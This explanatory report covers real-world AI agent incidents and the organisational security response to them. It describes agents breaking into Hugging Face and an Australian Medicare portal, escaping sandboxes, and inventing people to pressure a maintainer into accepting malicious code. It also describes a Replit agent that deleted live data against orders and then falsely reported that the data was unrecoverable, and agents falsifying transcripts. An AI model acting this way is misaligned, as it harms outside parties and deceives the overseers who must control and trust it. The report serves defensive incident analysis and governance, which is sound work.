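In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

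The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

The response was fast, but it came after a slow detection. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The alert also depended on the agent using Tor. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, which the test allowed, the same monitoring might have taken longer to detect the traffic.

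The monitoring didn't prevent the most serious harm, either. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected another file opened it in an isolated environment. AISI observes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because of human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Ending the runs didn't remove everything the agents had left behind. One agent had posted public messages inviting other agents to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to clean up. OpenAI had a similar problem on 19 July, when agents based on a different model used material that earlier agents had left on the package server to regain administrator control.

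### The Australian health statistics portal

The OpenAI agent in the Australian case had the much more ordinary task of researching public spending on medicines during an internal evaluation. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that on 18 June 2026 the agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to Services Australia, a government agency.

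Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, told reporters that the agent had tried several ways to get the information it was seeking. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) describes the portal's contents as non-sensitive, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Origo's *Kormányzati rendszerbe jutott be egy MI-ügynök* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, compared the portal's protection to a fence and the protection of national security information to a fortress.

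Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the activity at the time. OpenAI found it in August, after it had ended, during a broad review of misbehaviour by its models, and told Services Australia. Albanese ordered an investigation that will also look at why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

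The review may not be complete. When Albanese announced the breach, officials were checking three more systems, belonging to a national health institute, a state crime statistics bureau and a state health department. On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported another case.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent as an ordinary customer and posting about it on X. The agent had access to the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It deleted the data even though Lemkin had declared a freeze and told it to change nothing without permission.

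Lemkin, not Replit, discovered the loss. The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback feature. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

The freeze was the weakest kind of application control because it worked only if the model obeyed it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded on X that the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode that would let the agent plan but not make changes. With separate databases, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data.

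### The four cases compared

| Case | Application control that failed or was absent | External limit that would have mattered | Time to detection | Time to containment | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards | No route to the internet through shared services; narrower rights for Hugging Face's shared account | OpenAI: 11 days from renewed internet access to the 19 July alert. Hugging Face: at most 58 hours | OpenAI: 5.5 hours from the alert until it began stopping runs. Hugging Face: 58 hours from the first leak | Machines and credentials, yes; copied data, no |
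| AISI | Safeguards off; no instruction to leave outsiders alone | A list of permitted destinations | About 3 days | 1 hour from the alert | Mostly, by removing accounts and messages |
| Australian portal | The agent kept trying after the portal restricted its access | Stronger access checks at the portal | 6 to 11 weeks | Nobody intervened while it was happening | No, for files it had already read |
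| Replit | The agent disobeyed an instruction to change nothing | Separate development and live databases | Soon afterwards, by the customer | Too late, since the deletion was complete | Yes, by rollback |

The external limits in the third column are partly a matter of judgement, especially for the Australian portal. The agent had a good reason to visit a public statistics site, so a list of permitted destinations might well have included it. Only the portal could reliably tell which files were public.

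### Noticing, tracing and telling

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, attribution means finding out which agent did it and whose agent it is, and notification means telling the people affected. An organisation can be quick at one and very slow at another.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, but when it published its disclosure on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible or which model was behind it. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data, unaware that its own agents were the attackers. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* cites a timeline from OpenAI's conference talk that dates that message to 16 July instead.

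The connection emerged on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and had found one of OpenAI's server names while investigating. OpenAI (2026) announced the link on 21 July.

Attribution was easy for AISI because the agents and machines were its own. It notified GitHub and contacted other affected parties before publishing its report, which Willison (2026) discussed in *Incident Report* on 5 August. The people the agents had targeted therefore waited up to about a week after the alert to be told.

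The main failure in the Australian case was in notifying the government. OpenAI found the breach in August and emailed a general Services Australia mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It hasn't given the exact day it found the breach, so the email came between 10 and 40 days after discovery. The agency passed the message to the national cyber security centre five days later, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 or 20 September. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and accepted that it should have told the government sooner, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

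A late notice also delays containment by the affected organization. Until Services Australia heard from OpenAI, it had no reason to close the gap the agent had used or to check whether anyone else had used it. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of its 19 July alert, so it could give notice faster than it did with Services Australia.

### Was there time to act?

Monitoring had some successes in these cases. AISI stopped everything within an hour of its alert, and Hugging Face's security team removed the agents without knowing where they came from. Even OpenAI's staff took the compromised package server offline on the day they opened an incident.

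The Hugging Face timeline also shows that operators can have plenty of time to stop harm. An hour after the first leak, it was too late to keep the first credentials secret. But the agents didn't run a command on Hugging Face's machines for another ten hours, and they gained wide administrator rights six and a half hours after that. The five and a half hours OpenAI took on 19 July would have been fast enough to prevent nearly all the damage if they had begun at the first leak.

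Replit's customer had no time to limit the damage, because it was complete as soon as the deletion finished. As with a leaked ledger, monitoring could have helped only by pausing the action before it ran.

OpenAI is confident that better monitoring would have been enough in July. It now monitors its models' reasoning in more of its research, and says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often reasoned very openly about cheating. But OpenAI developed and checked this monitoring with hindsight, and hasn't reported how many false alarms it raises.

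Paging staff earlier might not have changed much by itself, because OpenAI's staff had been receiving warnings for weeks. An internal team saw some of the behaviour in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes this view, and the June decision to let the run continue is good evidence for it.

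OpenAI's new rules address that decision more directly than the new monitor does. In June, the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also developing a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers a page.

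This will be expensive if false alarms are common, as they usually are when harmful actions are rare. It also requires someone with the authority to stop important work at night. A post-mortem for heads of security recommends agreeing in advance who has the authority to order a shutdown, according to a SANS page by one of its co-authors.

Monitoring also depends on records that agents can't falsify. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained some small-scale falsification of this kind. OpenAI found no attempt that affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. These findings are hard to reconcile fully, though an intact log can still record a misleading command. They still strengthen the case for checking agents' transcripts against operating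 system records.

### Was basic isolation missing?

The response times may matter less than the lack of basic barriers that could have prevented most of these incidents. AISI had left internet access open, Replit had let an agent change live data while it was still developing an application, and Hugging Face had an account with far too many permissions.

Anthropic's experience supports this reading. It reports four incidents in which Claude reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. A correctly configured network would have prevented all four without anyone having to monitor Claude.

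OpenAI's case fits less neatly, because its agents were in sandboxes and had no direct connection to the internet. But many sandboxes shared one server and one credential, so a flaw in that server let agents communicate and get out. On 6 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents found others. It has now removed the package server from that environment and plans two independent layers of network control, so that agents would have to defeat both.

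Weak isolation best explains why the incidents began, since each involved access that the agent's task didn't require or a route that nobody had properly closed. But an organisation can't be sure that its barriers work, and OpenAI's rebuilt server lasted less than two days. So someone has to notice when a barrier fails, which is much easier if there are few legitimate ways out. If AISI's agents had been restricted to a short list of download sites, a single attempt to contact anything else would have justified an alert.

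Some evidence also supports the third possibility, that better application controls would have prevented the behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym with the software and instructions that its customers' coding agents use. Attempts to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of their previous rate. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs that OpenAI tested. These results come from the test that prompted the changes, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

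### Unusual tests and missing cases

Three of the four incidents happened during evaluations, and in two of those the operator had removed safeguards from an agent and told it to attack something. An agent that pays invoices is not told to attack anything, and its supplier's safeguards are normally on. The frequency of these incidents in laboratories is therefore a poor guide to how often a company's agents will break into another organisation.

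The Australian case is a partial exception because the agent was only looking up statistics, which companies routinely ask agents to do. Replit's customer wasn't running a test.

The response times could mislead in the other direction, because OpenAI and AISI employ specialists who study how agents misbehave, and few companies have comparable staff. Ax Sharma, head of research at the security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that if a leading AI laboratory can't see its own agent probing an outside system in real time, companies should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring. He is probably right about companies with very little monitoring, though a company with one agent and three permitted destinations has far less to watch than OpenAI does.

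Public cases are also a poor sample of all cases. Suppose monitoring stops 99 of 100 incidents before they affect anyone outside the company. Only the remaining one becomes news, and a reader of the news would conclude that monitoring always fails. Incidents that nobody detects are also missing, and they bias the sample the opposite way. If a company has ten incidents, finds six within an hour and never finds the other four, its average detection time will look excellent because it includes only the six.

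Four incidents can't correct for either bias. They are good evidence of what can go wrong, such as an alert that leads to no action or an email that sits in the wrong mailbox, but not of how often such failures happen.

### Records that would settle the question

The evidence would be much better if many organisations recorded the same five times for every incident: the first harmful action, the first alert, the decision to stop the agent, the last harmful action and the notice to anyone affected. The decision needs to be recorded separately from the alert, because otherwise OpenAI's 27 June alert would count as a quick detection even though the run continued.

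Organisations would also have to report the number of tasks their agents had carried out and any incidents that a control stopped before harm occurred. Researchers could then calculate how often agents misbehave, how often an external limit stops them and how often the outcome depends on a person reacting in time.

Operators have to search for incidents they missed at the time. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Such scans could uncover missed incidents later, as OpenAI's August review did with the Australian breach, but they can miss misbehaviour that their designers didn't think to look for.

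Drills can provide cases more quickly. A company could have a test agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action at random times, including weekends, and measure how long staff take to stop it. If they stop it within an hour in 29 drills in a row, the company can be 95% confident that they would do so at least 90% of the time (0.9^29 is just under 5%). That holds only if staff don't know when to expect a drill, and only for incidents that resemble the drills.

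Outsiders need access to check such records. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR's August investigation covered many of the transcripts but not OpenAI's own investigation process. To learn why a run continued after an alert, investigators would also need the alert logs and the messages between responders.

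The most useful comparison would be between how long an organisation takes to stop an agent and how long the agent needs to do serious damage. A well-staffed response team could prevent most of the damage if agents usually need hours to cause it, as at Hugging Face, but if they usually need only seconds, as at Replit, the money would be better spent on external limits and backups than on a response team.

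## Who is responsible, and what teams and tools are needed

Two of the worst delays in those incidents happened mainly because information reached people who had no clear duty to act on it. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test run continue after an alert, and OpenAI's warning to Services Australia went to a general mailbox. An organisation can avoid much of this by deciding in advance who is responsible for each part of an agent's security, including the parts that belong to its suppliers.

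### Model provider, agent developer and deploying organisation

A model provider trains and runs the model. An agent developer builds the harness, prompts and tools around it. The deploying organisation assigns the agent work and gives it access to the organisation's systems. OpenAI filled all three roles in its July test, but a business may well buy an agent from a software firm that rents the model from a separate provider.

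OpenAI's guide divides responsibility according to who runs the agent. An "enterprise-managed" agent runs on infrastructure that the deploying organisation controls, and the provider supplies only the model's answers. A "platform-managed" agent runs on a provider's platform. The division comes out roughly like this:

| Matter | Enterprise-managed | Platform-managed |
|---|---|---|
| The model service | Provider | Provider |
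| Harness and the machines it runs on | Deploying organisation | Platform |
| Stored credentials | Deploying organisation | The platform protects them; the deploying organisation limits what they open |
| Who may use the agent, with what data and which approvals | Deploying organisation | Deploying organisation |
| The outcome | Deploying organisation | Deploying organisation |

OpenAI sells models and agent products, so it benefits from a rule that makes the customer responsible for the outcome. The rule is reasonable for the subscription renewal, since only the company using the invoice agent knows which commitments it has authorised. It is less reasonable for faults that the customer can't see or fix, such as a new model version that fails more often to follow earlier instructions.

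In many deployments, the supplier runs some parts of the system and the customer runs others. For example, a company might buy a hosted invoice agent but run the connector to its ledger on its own server. If the connector exposes the whole ledger, that is the company's mistake, even though the request came from the supplier's platform. OpenAI warns that a provider doesn't become responsible for a customer's connector just because a remote agent sends it a request.

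OpenAI's two categories leave out the separate agent developer, who may be a contractor with no further duties after delivery. In that case, the deploying organisation needs someone else to maintain the prompts and tests. The organisation also depends on suppliers for evidence. OpenAI suggests finding out what records a platform can provide, and asking vendors for threat models and past security audits before connecting their tools. A contract could add a deadline for delivering those records, notice of model changes and a contact who is available at night.

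### Four stages and their audiences

The Five Eyes guidance divides the work by stage instead. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners name a main audience for each:

| Stage | Main audience | Examples of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity; build in points where people can interrupt it |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Test with simulated attacks; make it possible to return to an earlier version |
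| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Assign ownership of risks; increase access in phases |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitor the agent; audit its privileges; approve high-impact actions |

The guidance also says when the other groups should read a section that isn't mainly for them. Developers, for example, should check that their product supports the operating advice. An operator can't interrupt an agent halfway through a task if the developer provided no way to do it.

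The stages are less helpful for deciding who does what. The development advice includes training the model in simulated environments, which a firm that builds an agent on someone else's model usually can't do. Vendors and operators also share the deployment and operation stages, with no division of tasks between them. An organisation can use the Five Eyes list to find out what needs doing, and OpenAI's division to decide which company should do it.

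Making each team responsible only for its own component isn't enough either, because nobody is then responsible for the overall result. The agencies describe several agents that plan, retrieve information and approve a payment together, and make an error. The logs are fragmented, and nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused it. The agencies therefore want policies to define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. For the invoice agent, one person should be responsible for the result, whichever component fails.

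### What the surveys show about ownership

Surveys suggest that many organisations haven't got this far. The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance published two in April 2026, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* and *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*. A security company paid for each survey and helped write the questions, and the respondents were IT and security professionals.

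| Sponsor | Survey dates | Responses | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity, which sells security and governance software for agents | September and November 2025 | 445 | 8% say agents never exceed their permissions; 47% had a security incident involving an agent in the past year; 31% have formally adopted a policy on agents |
| Token Security, which sells identity-based security for agents | January 2026 | 418 | 82% found previously unknown agents in the past year; 65% had an incident involving an agent; 21% have a formal process for retiring agents |

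The survey in the alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) supports the claim that violations are common, but not that they are routine almost everywhere. In it, 53% of respondents said that agents exceed their permissions occasionally or sometimes, and 8% said never. The remaining 39% gave some other answer, which could include "rarely" or "don't know". Zenity's chief executive said that violations are routine for nine in ten organisations, but that figure counts everyone who didn't answer "never".

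In Token's survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had found agents they didn't know about. At least half of the respondents must belong to both groups (68 + 82 − 100 = 50), so organizations evidently need to search for agents even when they are confident that they can see them.

Ownership is also patchy. Only 15% of respondents to Zenity's survey said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. When something goes wrong, 58% need five hours or more to detect it and respond. Just 16% were highly confident of detecting threats specific to agents, and 13% felt highly prepared for coming regulation.

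These were online surveys of people who chose to answer, so the usual margins of error don't apply. Two surveys only a few months apart differ by 18 percentage points in the share reporting an incident, which suggests that wording and recruitment strongly affect the results. The sponsors also tend to sell a remedy for the problem the survey finds. In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance announced a survey for the identity company Aembit in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. In another of its surveys, for Strata Identity, 84% doubted that they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access. The direction of these results is believable, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

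### Extend the existing team or build a new one

Organisations that accept the problem still disagree about who should fix it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise handling agents within existing security frameworks instead of treating AI security as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems are ordinary IT systems in most respects. These systems run on the same machines and networks as other IT and face many of the same threats, so existing methods of controlling access and responding to incidents should cover them.

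Most of the organisations that answered NIST's request for comments seem to favour extending existing frameworks. Wallsten counts more than 80 substantive filings and finds that this was the most common position. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, all wanted NIST to add supplements on agents to its current publications. There is a little more tension in NIST's official summary, AI 800-5, where Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement that agents bring new kinds of threat and that security concerns are holding back their adoption.

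However, these comments are mostly about documents. A company could follow one framework and still employ five people who work on nothing but agents.

SC Media recommends sending agents' records to the security tools a company already has, because a separate system for agents would produce "a second console nobody watches". To investigate a strange payment, an analyst needs the clerk's sign-in history, the records from the machine and the normal pattern of activity. All of these are in the existing tools, where the analysts already work. SC Media also recommends making this use of existing tools a condition when choosing any agent platform.

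The main argument for specialisation is that security staff need to understand the technology they are securing. Ahmed AbuGharbia, in an article for the SANS Institute, compares agents to cloud computing. Organisations that moved to the cloud without understanding it bought tools and wrote policies but had no real control, and cloud security became a separate discipline because securing the cloud required specialist knowledge. He expects the same with agents. If security staff can't question a design or propose a workable control, business units will go ahead without them.

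Forrester's *Agentic Development Security* argues for a new way of working in application security, supported by new platforms, for software that AI helps to write. Conventional security checks happen at separate stages and assume that people are writing the code. Coding agents work much faster than people, so Forrester calls for controls that run continuously and make some decisions automatically. Forrester acknowledges that no single vendor yet supplies everything it describes.

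Almost everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. AbuGharbia teaches a SANS course on the subject, and Forrester was preparing an evaluation of the vendors. Token Security's chief executive says older controls don't work for agents, a claim that helps sell Token's product. Companies that make existing tools likewise benefit from extending them. Elastic and Splunk, which sell tools for collecting and searching logs, both filed comments with NIST, and Elastic proposed an "Agentic SOC".

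The case for specialist knowledge is much stronger than the case for a separate console. SC Media concedes that standard alert rules miss an agent that quietly exceeds its task, and writing better rules takes someone who understands agents. It makes sense for most companies to have a few such specialists in the existing security team, using its tools. A company can test this arrangement by giving an analyst a staged incident. If the analyst can't use the usual system to trace the incident from the clerk's request to the payment, the company needs better records in that system and may need a specialised product to produce them.

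### Dividing the work on the invoice agent

Whichever structure a company chooses, the same jobs need doing. For the invoice agent, they might fall to these teams:

| Team | Before release | While the agent runs | Skill it may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner (the head of accounts) | States which payments the agent may make | Answers for the results and requests any new access | Describing a task precisely enough for software to check |
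| Developers | Build narrow tools and test them with malicious invoices | Retest after every change | Anticipating attacks written in ordinary language |
| Identity team | Registers the agent and sets up its credentials | Reviews access and removes it when the agent retires | Recording delegation from a person to an agent |
| Platform team | Sets up the sandbox, gateway and backups | Maintains them and restores lost data | Finding the actions that bypass the gateway |
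| SOC | Chooses alerts and rehearses the response | Watches, halts and investigates | Telling an agent's odd behaviour from harmful behaviour |
| Legal | Decides which commitments need a person's signature | Decides whom to notify after a leak | Understanding what the agent can commit to without a signature |

The table includes legal staff because the renewal was a contract. The e-signature company Docusign raised a larger example with NIST, in which a $1 million renewal goes through with no checkpoint.

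The SOC also needs to know what counts as an incident, because the agent may not have broken any rule. OpenAI proposes defining an incident broadly, as a failure or misuse that causes, or could plausibly cause, an unauthorised effect. Under that definition, the SOC would investigate an attempted renewal even if the payment system refused it.

Most of the missing skills come from not knowing how agents work. AbuGharbia recommends that security staff build an agent themselves, then learn how its parts receive information, choose tools and gain access. Even an afternoon of this would help the lawyers and the head of accounts too. It also helps buyers judge sales pitches, because someone who doesn't know how an agent works can't tell a good control from clever marketing.

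### Who approves access, halts the agent and restarts it

Suppose the head of accounts wants the invoice agent to read vendors' emails as well as their invoices. The head of accounts can explain why the work requires this access, but shouldn't approve it. A security specialist should check the new access against what the agent already has, since reading strangers' emails is riskier for an agent that can also see the ledger. The identity team then grants the access, preferably with an end date, as OpenAI recommends.

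New abilities added by a software update need the same review. The Five Eyes agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and want people, not the agent, to decide when approval is needed.

At night, the analyst on duty should be able to halt the agent without asking anyone. A mistaken halt might cost the company $500 in late fees and staff time, while a real attack might cost $50,000. If halting the agent would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1% (500 ÷ 50,000). In the earlier illustration of false alarms, an unchecked alarm had slightly less than a 1% chance of being real. If a few minutes of checking rules out half of the false alarms, the chance for the rest rises to almost 2%, which justifies a halt. The analyst therefore needn't believe an attack is likely before halting the agent, and managers shouldn't criticise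 a halt that turns out to have been unnecessary.

The threshold for halting an agent should be different if the agent keeps a hospital's systems running, because a mistaken halt could do serious harm. Before release, the business owner should set the threshold with the SOC and agree which functions the analyst can stop separately.

Restarting is less urgent, so more people can take part. The SOC and the developers confirm that the agent meets the restart conditions. The head of accounts accepts the remaining risk but can't overrule the SOC. If data has left the company, the legal team should also confirm that nobody needs the agent's current state as evidence.

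All of this depends on people who can be reached. Ben Beath of the technology consultancy Avanade has a rule that no agent goes live without a clearly identified person to contact if it breaks, according to IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*. Beath says that often nobody can really say who that person is. The person also needs a deputy, because the agent keeps working when they are on holiday.

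### A company with fifteen employees

A small company can't staff six teams. Wallsten reports that ACT, a trade association for app developers, was the only organisation to raise this directly with NIST. ACT warned that guidance written with the largest technology companies in mind could exclude small developers.

Most of the roles can be combined. In a company of fifteen people, the finance manager could own the invoice agent and an IT contractor could handle identity and the platform. The supplier would be the developer, an outside firm could monitor alerts, and the company's usual lawyer could read the contract. The agent's inventory entry would be one row in a spreadsheet.

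Different people should still hold some duties. The finance manager can request new access but shouldn't have the administrator password needed to grant it. A second person, perhaps the managing director, should approve changes to vendors' bank details. Companies already separate these duties to prevent fraud by employees, and the separation protects against a misled agent in the same way.

If nobody can respond at night, the agent shouldn't run at night. The contractor can set the agent's credentials to expire at six in the evening and let the clerk start a new task in the morning. Invoices can wait until then, and this costs far less than a night shift. A platform-managed agent also suits a small company because the supplier looks after the machines and the harness, though the company still has to decide what to connect to the agent.

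### Tools by function, and the order to get them

Existing products cover a good part of what agents need. SC Media names four kinds that should remain the foundation: software that collects and compares logs, known as SIEM; software that records what happens on laptops and servers; access management; and software that learns the normal behaviour of each user. For a company starting with a single agent, a reasonable order would be:

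| Order | Function | Often in place already | Likely addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inventory | A register of computers and software | Each agent's owner, purpose, access and permitted actions |
| 2 | Identity | Single sign-on and a store for passwords and keys | A separate identity for each agent, with short-lived credentials |
| 3 | Isolation | Firewalls, separate networks, virtual machines | A short list of destinations for each agent |
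| 4 | Logging | SIEM and records from laptops and servers | Tool calls and task numbers in a format the SIEM accepts |
| 5 | Recovery | Backups and a response plan | Backups the agent can't reach, and a way to repair its memory |
| 6 | Gateway | A relay for ordinary software requests | Default-deny rules for each tool |
| 7 | Detection | Alert rules and baselines for staff | Rules and baselines for agents |

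The inventory comes first because nobody can limit or monitor an agent they don't know about. Both the checklist in OpenAI's guide and the immediate steps recommended by the Cloud Security Alliance start with it. Giving each agent its own identity comes next, because without one, responders can't revoke a single agent's access or tell its actions from a clerk's.

Isolation comes early because it is cheap. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that a sandbox doesn't necessarily require a dedicated product, because firewall rules and separate networks can cut an agent off from live systems and the internet. She advises checking for open ports that could let the agent out. Recovery and the gateway have to be ready before the agent can change anything. An agent that only reads can start without either, provided it cannot send out what it reads.

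Detection comes last because baselines need weeks of records. Until then, the company should still watch the agent with a few simple alerts, such as one for any tool call outside the agent's task, which can start on the first day. Specialised products are most useful for detection and for finding unapproved agents. Hollis sees value in "guardian agents", which combine fixed rules with AI to monitor other agents. Cheaper options are also appearing. The chipmaker Nvidia announced an open-source platform in September 2026 that combines monitoring, restricted workspaces and access controls.

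A company with hundreds of agents might buy a discovery tool first, because keeping the inventory by hand would be impractical. Buyers of any size should ask a vendor to demonstrate the product on one of their own agents. The product should be able to halt a single task, show who authorised it and send its records to the existing SIEM. Being able to export records also makes it easier to replace an unsatisfactory product, which matters because no vendor covers everything yet.

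### The American cases

The law is also beginning to affect who is responsible for an agent. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large.

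Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK reports that these incidents are times when OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents in testing, not confirmed cyberattacks.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for a company of that size. A court could count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. The other remedies matter more. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue. The suit would also force OpenAI to add monitoring systems and secure test environments,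 according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and said it has strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has ruled on the claims.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is looking at similar questions. In October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced that the state had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

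These cases concern AI laboratories, and California's case is about a laboratory's own tests. They don't settle who pays when a customer's invoice agent sends money to the wrong account. But their claims about misleading statements matter to any company that advertises its agents as secure. Its legal team should ask the security operations center (SOC) whether the records support the advertisement.

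### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives deployers duties of their own. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the most demanding ones. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) give the current dates:

| In force from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring and, with exceptions, recognising emotions at work |
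| 2 August 2026 | Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and must tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit checks and critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |

Breaking the August 2026 transparency rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since that date, providers must also make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This would matter if the invoice agent wrote to vendors. A company that built the agent itself may count as both its provider and its deployer.

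The amendment also replaced deployers' duty to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they must now take measures to support that knowledge, such as training for particular roles. Deployers of high-risk systems must also make sure that the people overseeing those systems are competent. A training certificate will be poor evidence of competence if those people approve requests without reading them, as many users of coding agents seem to.

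The 2027 duties probably don't apply to the invoice agent, because paying invoices isn't among the high-risk uses that Legal 500 lists. They would apply to a recruiter's agent that scores CVs. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which uses count as high-risk (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

High-risk systems in use before the relevant date are generally subject to the new duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. That exemption may not last long for agents, which are often given new models and tools. The legal team will need the developers' record of changes to know whether the exemption still applies.

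In the United States, NIST's work on agents creates no equivalent duties, because it is meant to produce voluntary guidelines. But Wallsten expects a published NIST standard to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and to appear in government contracts and insurance terms. If so, a company whose agent pays a fraudster may have to show that it followed the standard, which it can do only if someone was responsible for keeping the records.
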